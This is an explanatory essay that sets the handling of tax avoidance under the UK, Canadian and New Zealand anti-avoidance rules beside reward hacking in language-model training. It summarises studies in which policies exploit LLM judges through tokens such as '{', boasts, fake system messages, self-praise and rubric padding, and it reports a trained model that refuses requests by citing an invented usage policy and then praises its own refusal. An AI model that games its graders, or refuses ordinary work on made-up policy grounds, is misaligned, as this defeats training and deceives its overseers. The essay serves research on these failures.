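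Some plans also reached the panel again in a different form. In March 2020 the panel rejected a plan to reduce inheritance tax by buying shares in a new company and giving them to an employee trust. It rejected a similar plan in October 2024. Of the two opinions in January 2026, one concerned newly acquired shares and the other shares in an existing company. Promoters might have changed the plan in response to the 2020 opinion. But a transaction can take three or four years to reach the panel, so they may equally have sold all the versions before anybody had ruled on one.

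#### Thirteen years without a ruling from a tribunal

*Wired Orthodontics*, a case about the gold scheme, could have produced the first ruling on the GAAR's test. Tax Journal's *GAAR opinions appeals* describes it as the first case in which HMRC relied on a panel opinion before a tribunal. In January 2023 the tribunal decided that the gold was earnings under ordinary tax law, so it declined to consider the GAAR. Tax Journal's *Other cases that caught our eye* (2024) reports that the Upper Tribunal refused permission to appeal in August 2024, which made the decision final. No British tribunal appears to have ruled on the test since.

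The decision does show how a tribunal can deal with a purpose that somebody has supplied. The directors suggested that the scheme had helped them raise funds when they could not borrow elsewhere. The tribunal said this made little sense, because the company could have lent them the money at far lower cost. It also gave little weight to the scheme's documents as evidence of intent. Asking whether a cheaper route would have achieved the same result is harder to game than asking for a business reason, because writing a memo doesn't change what the scheme cost.

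The penalty helps to explain why there are so few appeals. A taxpayer who accepts the panel's view and corrects the return in time can avoid it, while one who fights HMRC over the GAAR and loses pays an extra 60% of the tax. For example, a taxpayer might risk a £60,000 penalty to save £100,000 in tax. Ignoring legal costs, an appeal is then worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 37.5%, and few people would put it that high after the panel had called their scheme unreasonable.

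### Did HMRC choose easy cases first?

HMRC decides which cases the panel sees, so it could game the process too. After the first opinion, Tax Journal's commentator predicted that HMRC would refer mass-marketed schemes from smaller promoters to build a record of wins, and would avoid large companies, where a defeat would be embarrassing.

Later events fit that prediction. Tax Journal's *GAAR advisory panel publishes new opinions* (2017) reports that two of the next three opinions dealt with gold schemes much like the first. Ministers told Parliament in April 2019 that HMRC had won every case. In 2021 the panel remarked that nobody should be surprised when it reached the same conclusion again. By June 2022, at least 80% of the published opinions concerned contrived ways of paying employees or directors. *Wired Orthodontics* later confirmed that HMRC hadn't needed the GAAR to defeat the first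 scheme.

There are innocent explanations for the same pattern. A marketed scheme has many users, so one opinion can settle hundreds of disputes, years before a final court judgment would. HMRC also needs to involve the panel before it can penalise a scheme's enablers. The commentator who made the prediction thought that most large companies did nothing that came close to triggering the GAAR. A tax authority with no interest in its record might therefore have picked much the same cases. To tell whether concern for its record influenced HMRC's choices, we would need to know which cases it considered but didn't refer, and it doesn't publish them. The claim is plausible, but the record of wins can't prove it, for the same reason that Canada's even split in court couldn't prove that its judges were inconsistent.

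The choice of cases also affects how we should judge the panel. When Parliament created the GAAR, the TUC, which represents Britain's trade unions, objected in *The Deficiencies in the General Anti-Abuse Rule* that the members would come from the tax profession and the tax departments of big companies, the people most likely to devise or use avoidance schemes. It wanted one of the three people on each case to have the standing of a judge, and supported including an HMRC official. In *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013), Tax Research UK made the same complaint about the first appointments. It admitted that it knew none of the members, but expected such people to tolerate more avoidance than the public would.

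The TUC was plainly wrong to predict that the panel would refuse its consent in most cases. It may have been right to predict that HMRC would be so afraid of a refusal that it would refer only the safest cases. If so, the panel's record doesn't rule out leniency, since even a lenient panel would have rejected the gold scheme. The best test so far is the 2022 loan case, in which the panel let an arrangement stand even though it defeated the law's policy. That single case can't settle whether the panel was applying the profession's view of what is reasonable, as a critic could say, or properly refusing to write a law that Parliament had left out.

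Tax Adviser complained that opinions on so many similar schemes teach honest taxpayers little about where the GAAR begins to apply. Aggressive advisers learn just as little from them, because thirty findings that blatant schemes are unreasonable give almost no guidance on a plan that is merely doubtful. The one finding for a taxpayer was more useful to advisers because it listed the facts that led to it. If HMRC referred more borderline cases, ordinary companies would know better what they may do, and advisers would have more such lists to work from.

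## How do trained models exploit reward models and LLM judges?

British advisers have had about thirty panel opinions to learn from since 2017. A language model in training can receive tens of thousands of scores in a few hours, so it has far more chances to run into a flaw in the judge.

What the model learns depends on what goes into the score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an LLM judge's score for an answer as a sum:

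score = true quality + bias + noise

A grader is biased when its scores depend on features of the answer that don't make it better, such as self-praise. Its scores can also contain random errors, or noise, which a second grading of the same answer might reverse.

### Why training pushes on the bias

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes several answers and the judge scores them. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and usually dividing by the spread of the scores. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

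As a made-up example, suppose all the answers to a prompt are equally good, the judge adds 1 point for self-praise, and random noise adds or subtracts 2 points. In any one group of answers, noise affects the scores more than self-praise does. But noise raises the scores of answers with and without self-praise equally often, so its effects cancel over thousands of answers. The judge adds the point for self-praise every time, so the policy learns to praise itself more and more.

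Real improvements in quality raise the score just as reliably, but they often take longer. A policy may have to learn some medicine to give a better medical answer, whereas it can start praising its own answers right away.

Experiments with purely random errors show how little they can matter. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write short programs and reversed every test result for randomly chosen groups of answers. If a group's results are reversed with probability *p*, an advantage of *A* becomes −*A* with that probability, so its average is

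(1 − *p*) × *A* − *p* × *A* = (1 − 2*p*) × *A*

At *p* = 20%, training still moves the model in the right direction, with 60% of the usual strength. The model's score on new problems was within 1 percentage point of what clean training achieved, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower, though the margins of error allow larger losses. Noise can do more harm than this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that reversing the results of just 10% of individual answers, instead of whole groups, lowered scores by 3 to 4.7 points.

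Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time, so their main experiments don't cover a judge that consistently makes the same mistake. Egashira, Vero and colleagues built such mistakes into a program that checked arithmetic in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). In one experiment, the program accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The policy learned to open with that word and still did most of the sums correctly, but it stopped improving at 64% accuracy, compared with 86% after clean training. In another experiment, where the word was "python", the policy began to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell below 1%.

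The number of errors the program made at the start of training did not reliably predict how much harm they would do. Accuracy levelled off when the program accepted near misses on either side of the correct answer. When it accepted them on only one side, it made fewer errors at first but training went worse, apparently because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low. Wrongly rejecting correct answers did less harm. When one program rejected every correct answer written in English, one of the models learned to answer in Chinese.

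Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. They also warn that the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a model from the Qwen family.

### Overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first careful measurement of the effect. Human ratings were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised policies against the smaller models. The policies' scores from the smaller models kept rising, while their scores from the gold model rose and then fell.

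Let *d* measure how far optimisation has moved the policy from its starting point (it is the square root of a standard quantity, the KL divergence). When the policy writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the best, the gold score follows

*d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

where *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = *α* / (2*β*), and at twice that distance all the gain has gone. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log *d* in place of the second *d*.

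Noise alone doesn't easily explain the fall. If the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score would rise half as much as the smaller model's score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues inferred that either the noise behaved differently from this or something besides noise was involved. A bias that rewards worse answers could explain the fall.

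More preference data makes the reward model safer to optimise against, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the safe amount of optimisation, measured by KL divergence, grows only with the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles that amount and raises the achievable gain in quality by about 40%.

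### Which flaw will a policy find?

These curves show that optimisation eventually goes wrong, but not which flaw the policy will exploit. An LLM judge may accept a dozen kinds of worthless answer, most of which a policy may never use. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict, before training, which flaw the policy would exploit.

They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. An LLM judge compared each answer with the correct one and decided whether they matched. Earlier research had found that such judges sometimes accept a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a fake system message. Lyu and colleagues collected 14 patterns of this kind and measured two things for each: how often the starting policy produced it, and the judge's false-positive rate, meaning how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying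 the two by the number of answers in a training step gives the pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded answers it can expect per step:

exposure = answers per step × how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

Each step had 256 answers, 8 for each of 32 problems. In one run, 2.13% of the starting policy's answers were boasts that its "advanced algorithms" had shown the answer to be correct, and the judge accepted 61% of such boasts. Another 0.59% were claims that unspecified theorems proved the answer, and the judge accepted 90% of those.

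- boasts: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 rewarded answers per step
- theorem claims: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 rewarded answers per step

A developer who tested only the judge would have worried more about the theorem claims. The policy exploited the boasts first, from step 60.

These rates are artificially high. Before seeding, only 19 of 174,760 answers from the policy fitted any of the 14 patterns. Even if the judge had accepted all 19, exposure would have been about 70 times too low for exploitation at the scale of these experiments. Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three versions of the policy, so the same judge could be paired with a policy that often wrote "{" and with one that rarely did.

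Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs of 300 steps each. Four judges accounted for 24 of them, half on hard problems and half on easy ones. Three more judges, held back to test the prediction, accounted for nine, all on hard problems. The last three runs used a policy without seeded patterns. Exploitation counted as having begun once the rate of wrong but accepted answers of one pattern had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two tests in a row.

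This happened in 12 runs. The table compares how well different measurements predicted it. The last column covers the 24 runs with the first four judges and gives the chance that a measurement ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measured before training | Runs in which it ranked the first exploited pattern highest | Chance of ranking an exploited pattern higher |
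|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| How often the policy produces the pattern | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate alone is nearly as good as exposure at separating patterns that a policy might exploit from those it won't. Exposure is much better at predicting which pattern the policy exploits first. In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern exploited had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest starting frequency.

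The clearest test came from six further runs with only two seeded patterns each, including the boasts and theorem claims above. In each run, one pattern was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. In all six, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure, which was the more common one in four runs and the one accepted more often in two.

Halving exposure also roughly doubled the number of steps before exploitation began, as expected if a policy needs a certain number of rewards before it adopts a pattern. In the 12 main runs and the six further ones, the pattern that took hold had first been rewarded a few hundred times. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs, though that threshold presumably depends on run length.

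Later behavior is harder to predict from the start of a run. In a second run with almost the same starting rates, boasts took hold at step 50, but theorem claims followed at step 70 and eventually replaced them. Once most answers are boasts, the average answer passes about 61% of the time, so theorem claims, which pass 90% of the time, have an advantage. In the first run, theorem claims had disappeared from the policy's answers by then, so they could not replace the boasts.

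### Why only on hard problems?

The policy had originally solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems. Exploitation occurred only on the hard problems in seven pairs, and it did not occur on the easy problems in any pair.

The reason lies in how GRPO compares answers. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of

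√(7 × (1 − *q*) / (8 × *q*))

A lone "{" has an advantage of about 2.5 when it is the only one of the eight answers accepted, and about 0.5 when it is one of six accepted. In the early steps of the actual runs, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones. An accepted trick's advantage was therefore about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem as on an easy one.

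Rejected tricks also count against the pattern, so it gains overall only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's ordinary answers. A boast that passes 61% of the time does much better than an honest attempt at a hard problem, which passes about 22%, but only about as well as an honest attempt at an easy one. Some patterns on easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4 and still did not gain overall.

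The two sets of problems also came from different sources, and Lyu and colleagues didn't repeat the training with problems from a single source. But the judges' acceptance rates differed by about as much when they checked problems from only one source, so difficulty is the likelier explanation.

### Why accuracy was a poor guide

Every judge from the main runs whose accuracy Lyu and colleagues measured was between 93% and 99% accurate on ordinary answers from the policy, half of them right and half wrong. One of them, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, was 97.9% accurate, yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model its developers built it from was only 93.3% accurate, and policies exploited it in one run of three. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the less accurate one. A third judge, xVerify, was barely more accurate than the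 first, at 98.5%, but it accepted none of the 14 patterns on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

An accuracy test can't reveal a flaw that none of its examples trigger. The policy naturally produces such a pattern in about one of every 9,000 answers, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably include none, even though training then makes the pattern common.

Accuracy also can't identify a particular pattern, because it is one figure for the whole judge. Its score of 0.379 in the table is based on only four judges, so it doesn't mean that accurate judges are generally more dangerous.

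### Blocking one pattern

Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the runs with a program that rejected one pattern outright, as a developer might after discovering a flaw. In two runs they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. This didn't change which pattern the policy ended up using, because it was already moving toward another one.

In the other two, they blocked the pattern that had won before. The policy moved to a different pattern, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than it had originally. In one case, the new pattern was the one with the next-highest exposure, as predicted. In the other, the prediction was wrong: fake system messages had the next-highest exposure, but the boasts won. The judge accepted fake system messages just 30% of the time, barely above the 26% for ordinary answers, so the policy had almost nothing to gain from them. A score that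 subtracts the ordinary acceptance rate came closer but still ranked the boasts second.

### How far the result carries

These results come from one small policy, one type of problem and a list of known patterns. A larger model may develop exploits that aren't on the list, and the detectors would miss them. The 12 runs with exploitation also started from only three versions of the policy, so they are less independent than they look.

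The seeding is the larger concern. In the main runs, the patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which no developer would do on purpose. The six runs with two patterns used only 3% to 3.8%, which is closer to what could happen by accident. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 1.2% of the training examples contained cheating, and two of the six models then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

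Policies can also learn to exploit flaws without help. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. It is unknown whether exposure would have predicted this, because a pattern that appears once in many thousands of answers is hard to measure beforehand.

Some newer judges resist the known patterns. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and "True" on 0.4%, and it never accepted the other patterns. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released the same year, accepted "{" on 85% of problems.

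### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

A judge grading mathematics usually has the correct answer to compare against. For medical advice or scientific explanations, developers often give the judge a rubric instead. The judge can misapply the rubric, and the rubric itself can be wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated these two sources of error.

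A model with 7 billion parameters was trained on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three better models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no part in training. Any gap between the training judge's scores and the panel's therefore came from the judges.

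With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the policy had newly persuaded the judge to credit and counted how many all three panel members rejected:

| Subject | Weak judge, start of training | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
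| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

By the end, most of what the policy was learning from the weak judge was how to get undeserved credit. The true share could be higher, because a criterion counted only if the panel was unanimous. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the other policy was still improving at the end. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

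The undeserved credits fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, for example by giving only a drug's dose when the criterion asked for its dose and side effects. In the second, it credited the answer for something the answer hadn't stated. In the third, it accepted an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but about one-seventh as often.

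Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the original medical model with the one trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it was given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it wasn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about 1 point for completeness but lost almost 3 for conciseness, about 1 for relevance and nearly 1 for factual correctness.

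The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted material. A longer answer with more claims therefore meets more of the criteria and loses little for false claims. Meeting the criteria this way is the nearest equivalent in AI training to a tax plan that satisfies every specific provision but defeats their purpose. The link between the rubrics' weighting and the model's behavior is only a correlation, since nobody retrained the model with a better-balanced rubric. Developers have tried dropping criteria at random during training or repairing the rubric beforehand, as *RubricArmor* (2026) describes.

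### Biases that researchers planted

Mahmoud and colleagues had to treat the panel as a stand-in for true quality. Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by creating the bias themselves. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second judge checked for a particular feature, which earned the answer an extra half-point. The difference between the totals with and without this bonus was the amount the policy gained from the bias.

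They tried four features (particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a rigid format) on two kinds of task, health questions and following instructions. The policy, with 4 billion parameters, exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations:

| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
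| Instructions | particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 steps, and a ratio below 1 means the opposite. If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones contain a blessing, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. Within each task, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature's ratio was higher. This is probably because training reinforces everything in a good answer, including features unrelated to its quality, so the feature becomes more common before the bonus has had much effect.

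This adds to the account of Lyu and colleagues, who measured only once, at the start, how often a policy produced each pattern. The two combinations that the policy never exploited fit their account better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy hardly ever found the bonus because blessings are rare in answers to ordinary instructions and the rigid format is rare in health advice.

Exploitation made the model worse on the health benchmark. It scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

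### Can anyone tell while it is happening?

The training judge's score can't distinguish real improvement from exploitation, because it rises in both cases. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks. Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

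The measure depends on the rubric, though, so it can't be expected to detect what the rubric omits. With the strong judge, the measure kept improving to the end, but the panel without the rubric still preferred the original model.

Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the training logs, without telling it about the planted bias, and asked when exploitation had begun. The agent could compare early answers with late ones and run its own statistics. It detected exploitation in all six cases, and its estimates of when it began were off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that read the policy's reasoning one step at a time missed three of the six, even when they could also see the scores. A single answer containing a compliment looks harmless, and the change is visible only across many answers. The researchers chose the biases and planted one in each case, so a mixture of natural biases could be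 harder to spot.

A better judge can also be exploited. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, the strong judge in the rubric study. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the familiar gap appeared, with their scores rising and the larger model's falling. When they reasoned before scoring, both scores rose, so the training appeared to have succeeded.

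The trained model had learned a routine that nobody planted. It refused the request, cited an invented usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then added an assessment praising the refusal. The routine worked against gpt-oss-120b and also against GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, where it let an old 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing. A small gap between the scores of a training judge and a better judge is therefore weak evidence of honest improvement, particularly as LLM judges tend to share mistakes.

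### Policies and tax advisers

An invented policy with its own favourable assessment is a little like a tax file that comes with a legal opinion assuming the facts it needs. In both tax and training, how far a loophole spreads depends on how often it is tried and how often the adjudicator accepts it. A loophole that only one adviser has noticed costs the treasury little, even if every court would accept it. Claiming a fear of creditors is a greater threat because any family business can do it, and Canadian judges had accepted the claim more than once.

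Blocking one route can be followed by a switch to another, both in model training and under anti-abuse rules. The models in Lyu and colleagues' experiment moved to another pattern within 20 steps. Britain's advisory panel has seen variants of a plan it had rejected, though promoters may not have been reacting to its opinion.

Each run in that experiment produced 76,800 graded answers, whereas Canadian courts decided 54 GAAR cases in 25 years. With so many attempts, a policy can output "{" by chance, and if the judge accepts it, training reinforces that output. A tax adviser who tried plans at random would lose their clients.

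A policy also risks less than a taxpayer when it tries a trick. A British taxpayer who loses a GAAR case may owe a penalty on top of the tax, but a policy that tries "{" and fails gets the same score as one that makes an honest attempt and fails. It loses almost nothing by bluffing on a problem it would probably get wrong anyway, which is why the hard problems were the dangerous ones. A developer could add a penalty for bluffing, but only for tricks that the judge or some other check can recognise.

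A trained model can also exploit a checker without intending to. The model that wrote fake Python did so because training had rewarded such answers, and it didn't need to know that the checker had a flaw. A court applying a purpose test can at least ask a taxpayer for evidence like the PwC emails, but the test would have nothing to examine in a model like this one.

Advisers have a large advantage over training because they can reason about the adjudicator in advance. Training can't reinforce an answer that the policy never produces, so a pattern with a starting frequency of zero has no exposure, even if the judge would reward it. An adviser can read one opinion, such as the panel's decision on the 2022 loan, and design a plan that nobody has tried. A tax authority that estimated exposure from past schemes would miss that plan.

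This difference may not last, since some models already reason about how they will be graded. A model that worked out which patterns its judge was likely to accept by mistake could deliberately produce them more often. Lyu and colleagues could measure the policy and the judge separately and multiply the results. If a policy adapts to the judge before it gets any reward, measuring it without that judge could greatly underestimate how often it produces such a pattern.

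## Which remedies have been tried, and what does each cost?

When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that a policy had been exploiting, the policy switched to another within 20 steps. Most remedies go further than blocking one exploit, by rewording the standard, giving people more guidance on how it applies, making the criteria harder to predict or improving the adjudicator. They usually reduce one failure but risk making another worse, and few people have measured that side effect.

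### A narrower standard

Britain narrowed its GAAR with the double reasonableness test, which spares any plan that somebody could reasonably defend.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that any tax specialist would call an ordinary plan unreasonable 10% of the time and an abusive one 80% of the time, independently of colleagues. If HMRC had to convince one specialist, it would defeat 10% of ordinary plans and 80% of abusive ones. If it had to convince each of three specialists, which is closer to the double test, it would defeat 0.1% of ordinary plans and 51% of abusive ones. The stricter test would protect almost all ordinary plans but let nearly half of the abusive ones succeed.

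Rulings also remain inconsistent. Two such panels of three would hardly ever disagree about an ordinary plan, but they would disagree about an abusive one half the time, compared with 32% for two specialists sitting alone. The test also helps advisers who buy opinions, since a respected specialist's defence of a plan is some evidence that a reasonable person can defend it.

Even a narrow GAAR may stop plans that British courts used to accept. *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance Breach...* (Prebble and Prebble, 2011) describes a land sale by the Bowater group. A tax on development gains applied only above £50,000. Bowater sold a one-fifth share of the land to each of five sister companies for £36,000, and each resold its share to the real buyer for £50,000. Each company gained £14,000, so none owed the tax. In 1988 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest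 court, accepted the arrangement.

Scotland has its own GAAR for the taxes it controls, and ICAS reports that its designers meant it to be wider than Britain's. Comparing the two could show the effect of the extra "reasonable" in the British test. But no court had tested the Scottish rule when ICAS compared them, after the British panel's first dozen opinions. No tribunal had ruled on the British test either, so nobody knows how many abusive plans its narrower wording lets through.

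### A broader standard and a penalty

In 2024, Canada widened the purpose test in its anti-avoidance rule, so that avoiding tax need only be one of a transaction's main purposes and not the primary one. In its 2022 consultation paper, the government argued that this would spare judges from ranking purposes in close cases and make it less useful to add "window dressing" to a plan. The government's own record suggests that the effect in court will be modest, because only 7 of its 24 losses since *Canada Trustco* were decided on purpose. Even under the wider test, the taxpayer might still have won some of those 7 on the question of abuse, though in *Loblaw* the judge had found a misuse of the law.

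In *The March 2023 GAAR Proposals*, a submission for the Canadian Chamber of Commerce, Suarez (2023) objected that the lower threshold would practically abolish the purpose test. The submission argued that a company that took tax advice and saved a lot of tax could hardly deny that tax was a main purpose. That seems right for large deals. The government's paper acknowledged that the old test had kept mainly commercial transactions out of the more complex inquiry into abuse. More of these transactions now depend on that inquiry, which is the vaguest part of the GAAR.

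The paper had also considered treating a choice made for tax reasons as a transaction in its own right, but Parliament did not adopt this. The change would have let a court examine the choice of currency in Canadian Pacific's loan, but it would also have opened routine decisions to challenge, such as whether to borrow money or issue shares.

The second change concerns economic substance. Under Canada's amended act, a significant lack of economic substance is "an important consideration that tends to indicate" abuse. One sign is that the taxpayer's risks and chances of profit stay the same, perhaps because money moves in a circle. Another is that the expected tax benefit exceeds the expected non-tax return, which excludes tax saved abroad. In *Canada Trustco*, the Supreme Court had held that economic substance matters only where the statute makes it relevant.

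The words "tends to indicate" are a compromise. If a lack of substance automatically meant abuse, the GAAR would catch people who do what Parliament wants. For example, someone might move savings into a registered retirement plan for the tax relief and buy the same shares there, taking the same investment risk as before.

A formula would have been more predictable. In its paper, the government considered one under which a transaction lacks substance if the tax benefit is more than ten times the expected profit. A scheme that saves $10 million would then pass with an expected profit of $1 million, and planners could build in just that much. Under the comparison in the act, the same scheme would need an expected return of $10 million, and even then it might not pass, because the comparison is only one factor. Suarez complained that economic substance can mean anything a reader wants. The listed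 factors partly address his complaint, but the list is open-ended and unweighted, much like the Australian list that divided the judges in PepsiCo.

The penalty is 25% of the extra tax. Before the penalty existed, the revenue agency said it kept finding plans that achieved the same results as ones the courts had already struck down. The paper suggested that a 10% penalty might deter nobody, while a 100% penalty might make people reluctant to apply the GAAR.

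Even a 25% penalty leaves a considerable incentive to try a scheme. Ignoring fees and interest, a scheme that saves $100 if it works and costs an extra $25 if it fails is worth trying unless the chance of failure is above 80%. Under Britain's 60% penalty, that threshold is 62.5%. Because many schemes escape detection, the chance of failure can be low even for a scheme that no court would accept.

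Taxpayers who disclose the transaction under Canada's reporting rules avoid the penalty. An honest company with a doubtful position can therefore report it and risk only the tax, but an aggressive company has less reason to disclose. If disclosure made an audit certain, a taxpayer who expected less than an 80% chance of detection without disclosure would do better not to disclose, leaving aside any sanction for failing to report.

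Suarez also argued that the government's record in court shows overreach. If officials used the GAAR only against clear abuse, he wrote, they should win at least 90% of cases, but they win about half. Clear cases tend to settle, however, and this selection effect weakens his argument. It is harder to dismiss his warning that government lawyers will say Parliament must have meant to change something, which puts decades of decisions in doubt. The government's paper also recognised this problem. When a legislature rewrites a standard, it gives up some of the certainty that decided cases have added.

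Nobody has measured the amendments' effect on avoidance or on ordinary business, and the government said it couldn't feasibly estimate the revenue. No court appears to have ruled on the new wording yet. The DAC decision of February 2026 was about the old wording but gives some idea of what the amendments can settle.

According to Aird & Berlis' *Federal Court of Appeal Applies GAAR to CCPC Planning*, both courts used the same legislative history. The Tax Court thought Parliament had created separate regimes for different kinds of company and left companies free to move between them. The appeal judges thought Parliament had a narrower purpose, to stop individuals from deferring tax on investment income by holding the investments through a private company. The amendments don't tell a judge how broadly to state a provision's purpose, so two courts could still disagree like this. But the appeal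 judges also stressed that DAC's move to the British Virgin Islands changed nothing economically, and the new provisions on substance would make a trial judge more likely to reach the same result as they did.

Alvarez & Marsal (2026) note that a specific rule had effectively ended new planning of this kind much sooner, in 2022. The GAAR was still useful against deals companies had already made.

### More guidance

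A taxpayer with an advance ruling no longer has to guess how the tax authority will treat an arrangement. In New Zealand, the ruling binds the tax commissioner even if it later proves mistaken, as Prebble and Prebble explain. This certainty is at least as valuable to an aggressive company that finds a lenient official as it is to an honest one.

New Zealand has kept most of its rulings on avoidance private, though enough is known to suggest that some were questionable. The public cannot see where the rulings draw the boundary, but specialists learn parts of it anyway, and Prebble and Prebble describe a profession split into an in-group and an out-group. The original proposal was to publish every ruling without names, which would remove the insiders' advantage by showing everyone the boundary. Some countries refuse to rule on avoidance, which prevents this problem but leaves honest taxpayers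 uncertain.

General guidance has had mixed results there as well. Since 1974 the commissioner has issued several statements on how the GAAR applies. Some of their examples were arguably wrong, and some passages encouraged taxpayers to rely on arguments that later proved untenable.

Canada's new penalty has a small safe harbour, which exempts taxpayers who could reasonably rely on their plan being "identical or almost identical" to one in published guidance or a court decision. They still owe the tax. The safe harbour protects people who copy an approved plan but not those who stretch it, so it gives advisers little help in testing the limits of the law. It also makes approved plans easier to sell in bulk. "Almost identical" is itself a standard, so courts will have to decide how much a copy may differ.

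A policy in training gets something like a free advance ruling on every answer it writes. Taxpayers dislike the fees and delays of a rulings office, but these limit how many variations an adviser can try. Clearer instructions may therefore be riskier in training than in tax. He et al. made judges more consistent by rewriting rules but did not train a policy on the new versions, so nobody knows whether those are also easier to game.

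### Criteria that change at random

If a policy learns to exploit features that the grader always rewards, the developer can reward those features only some of the time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random part of the rubric at each training step.

Researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and scientific questions, with rubrics that averaged nearly 30 criteria. The model being trained wrote 16 answers to each question. At every training step, the program chose again which criteria to ignore, always keeping at least three, and scored all 16 answers on the rest. The judge still graded all the criteria in a single call, so the method required no extra grading.

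GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. Every 20 steps, both it and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, the largest medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge rose to 72%. The table shows the average score from the stronger judge between steps 400 and 600.

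| Parameters | Subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
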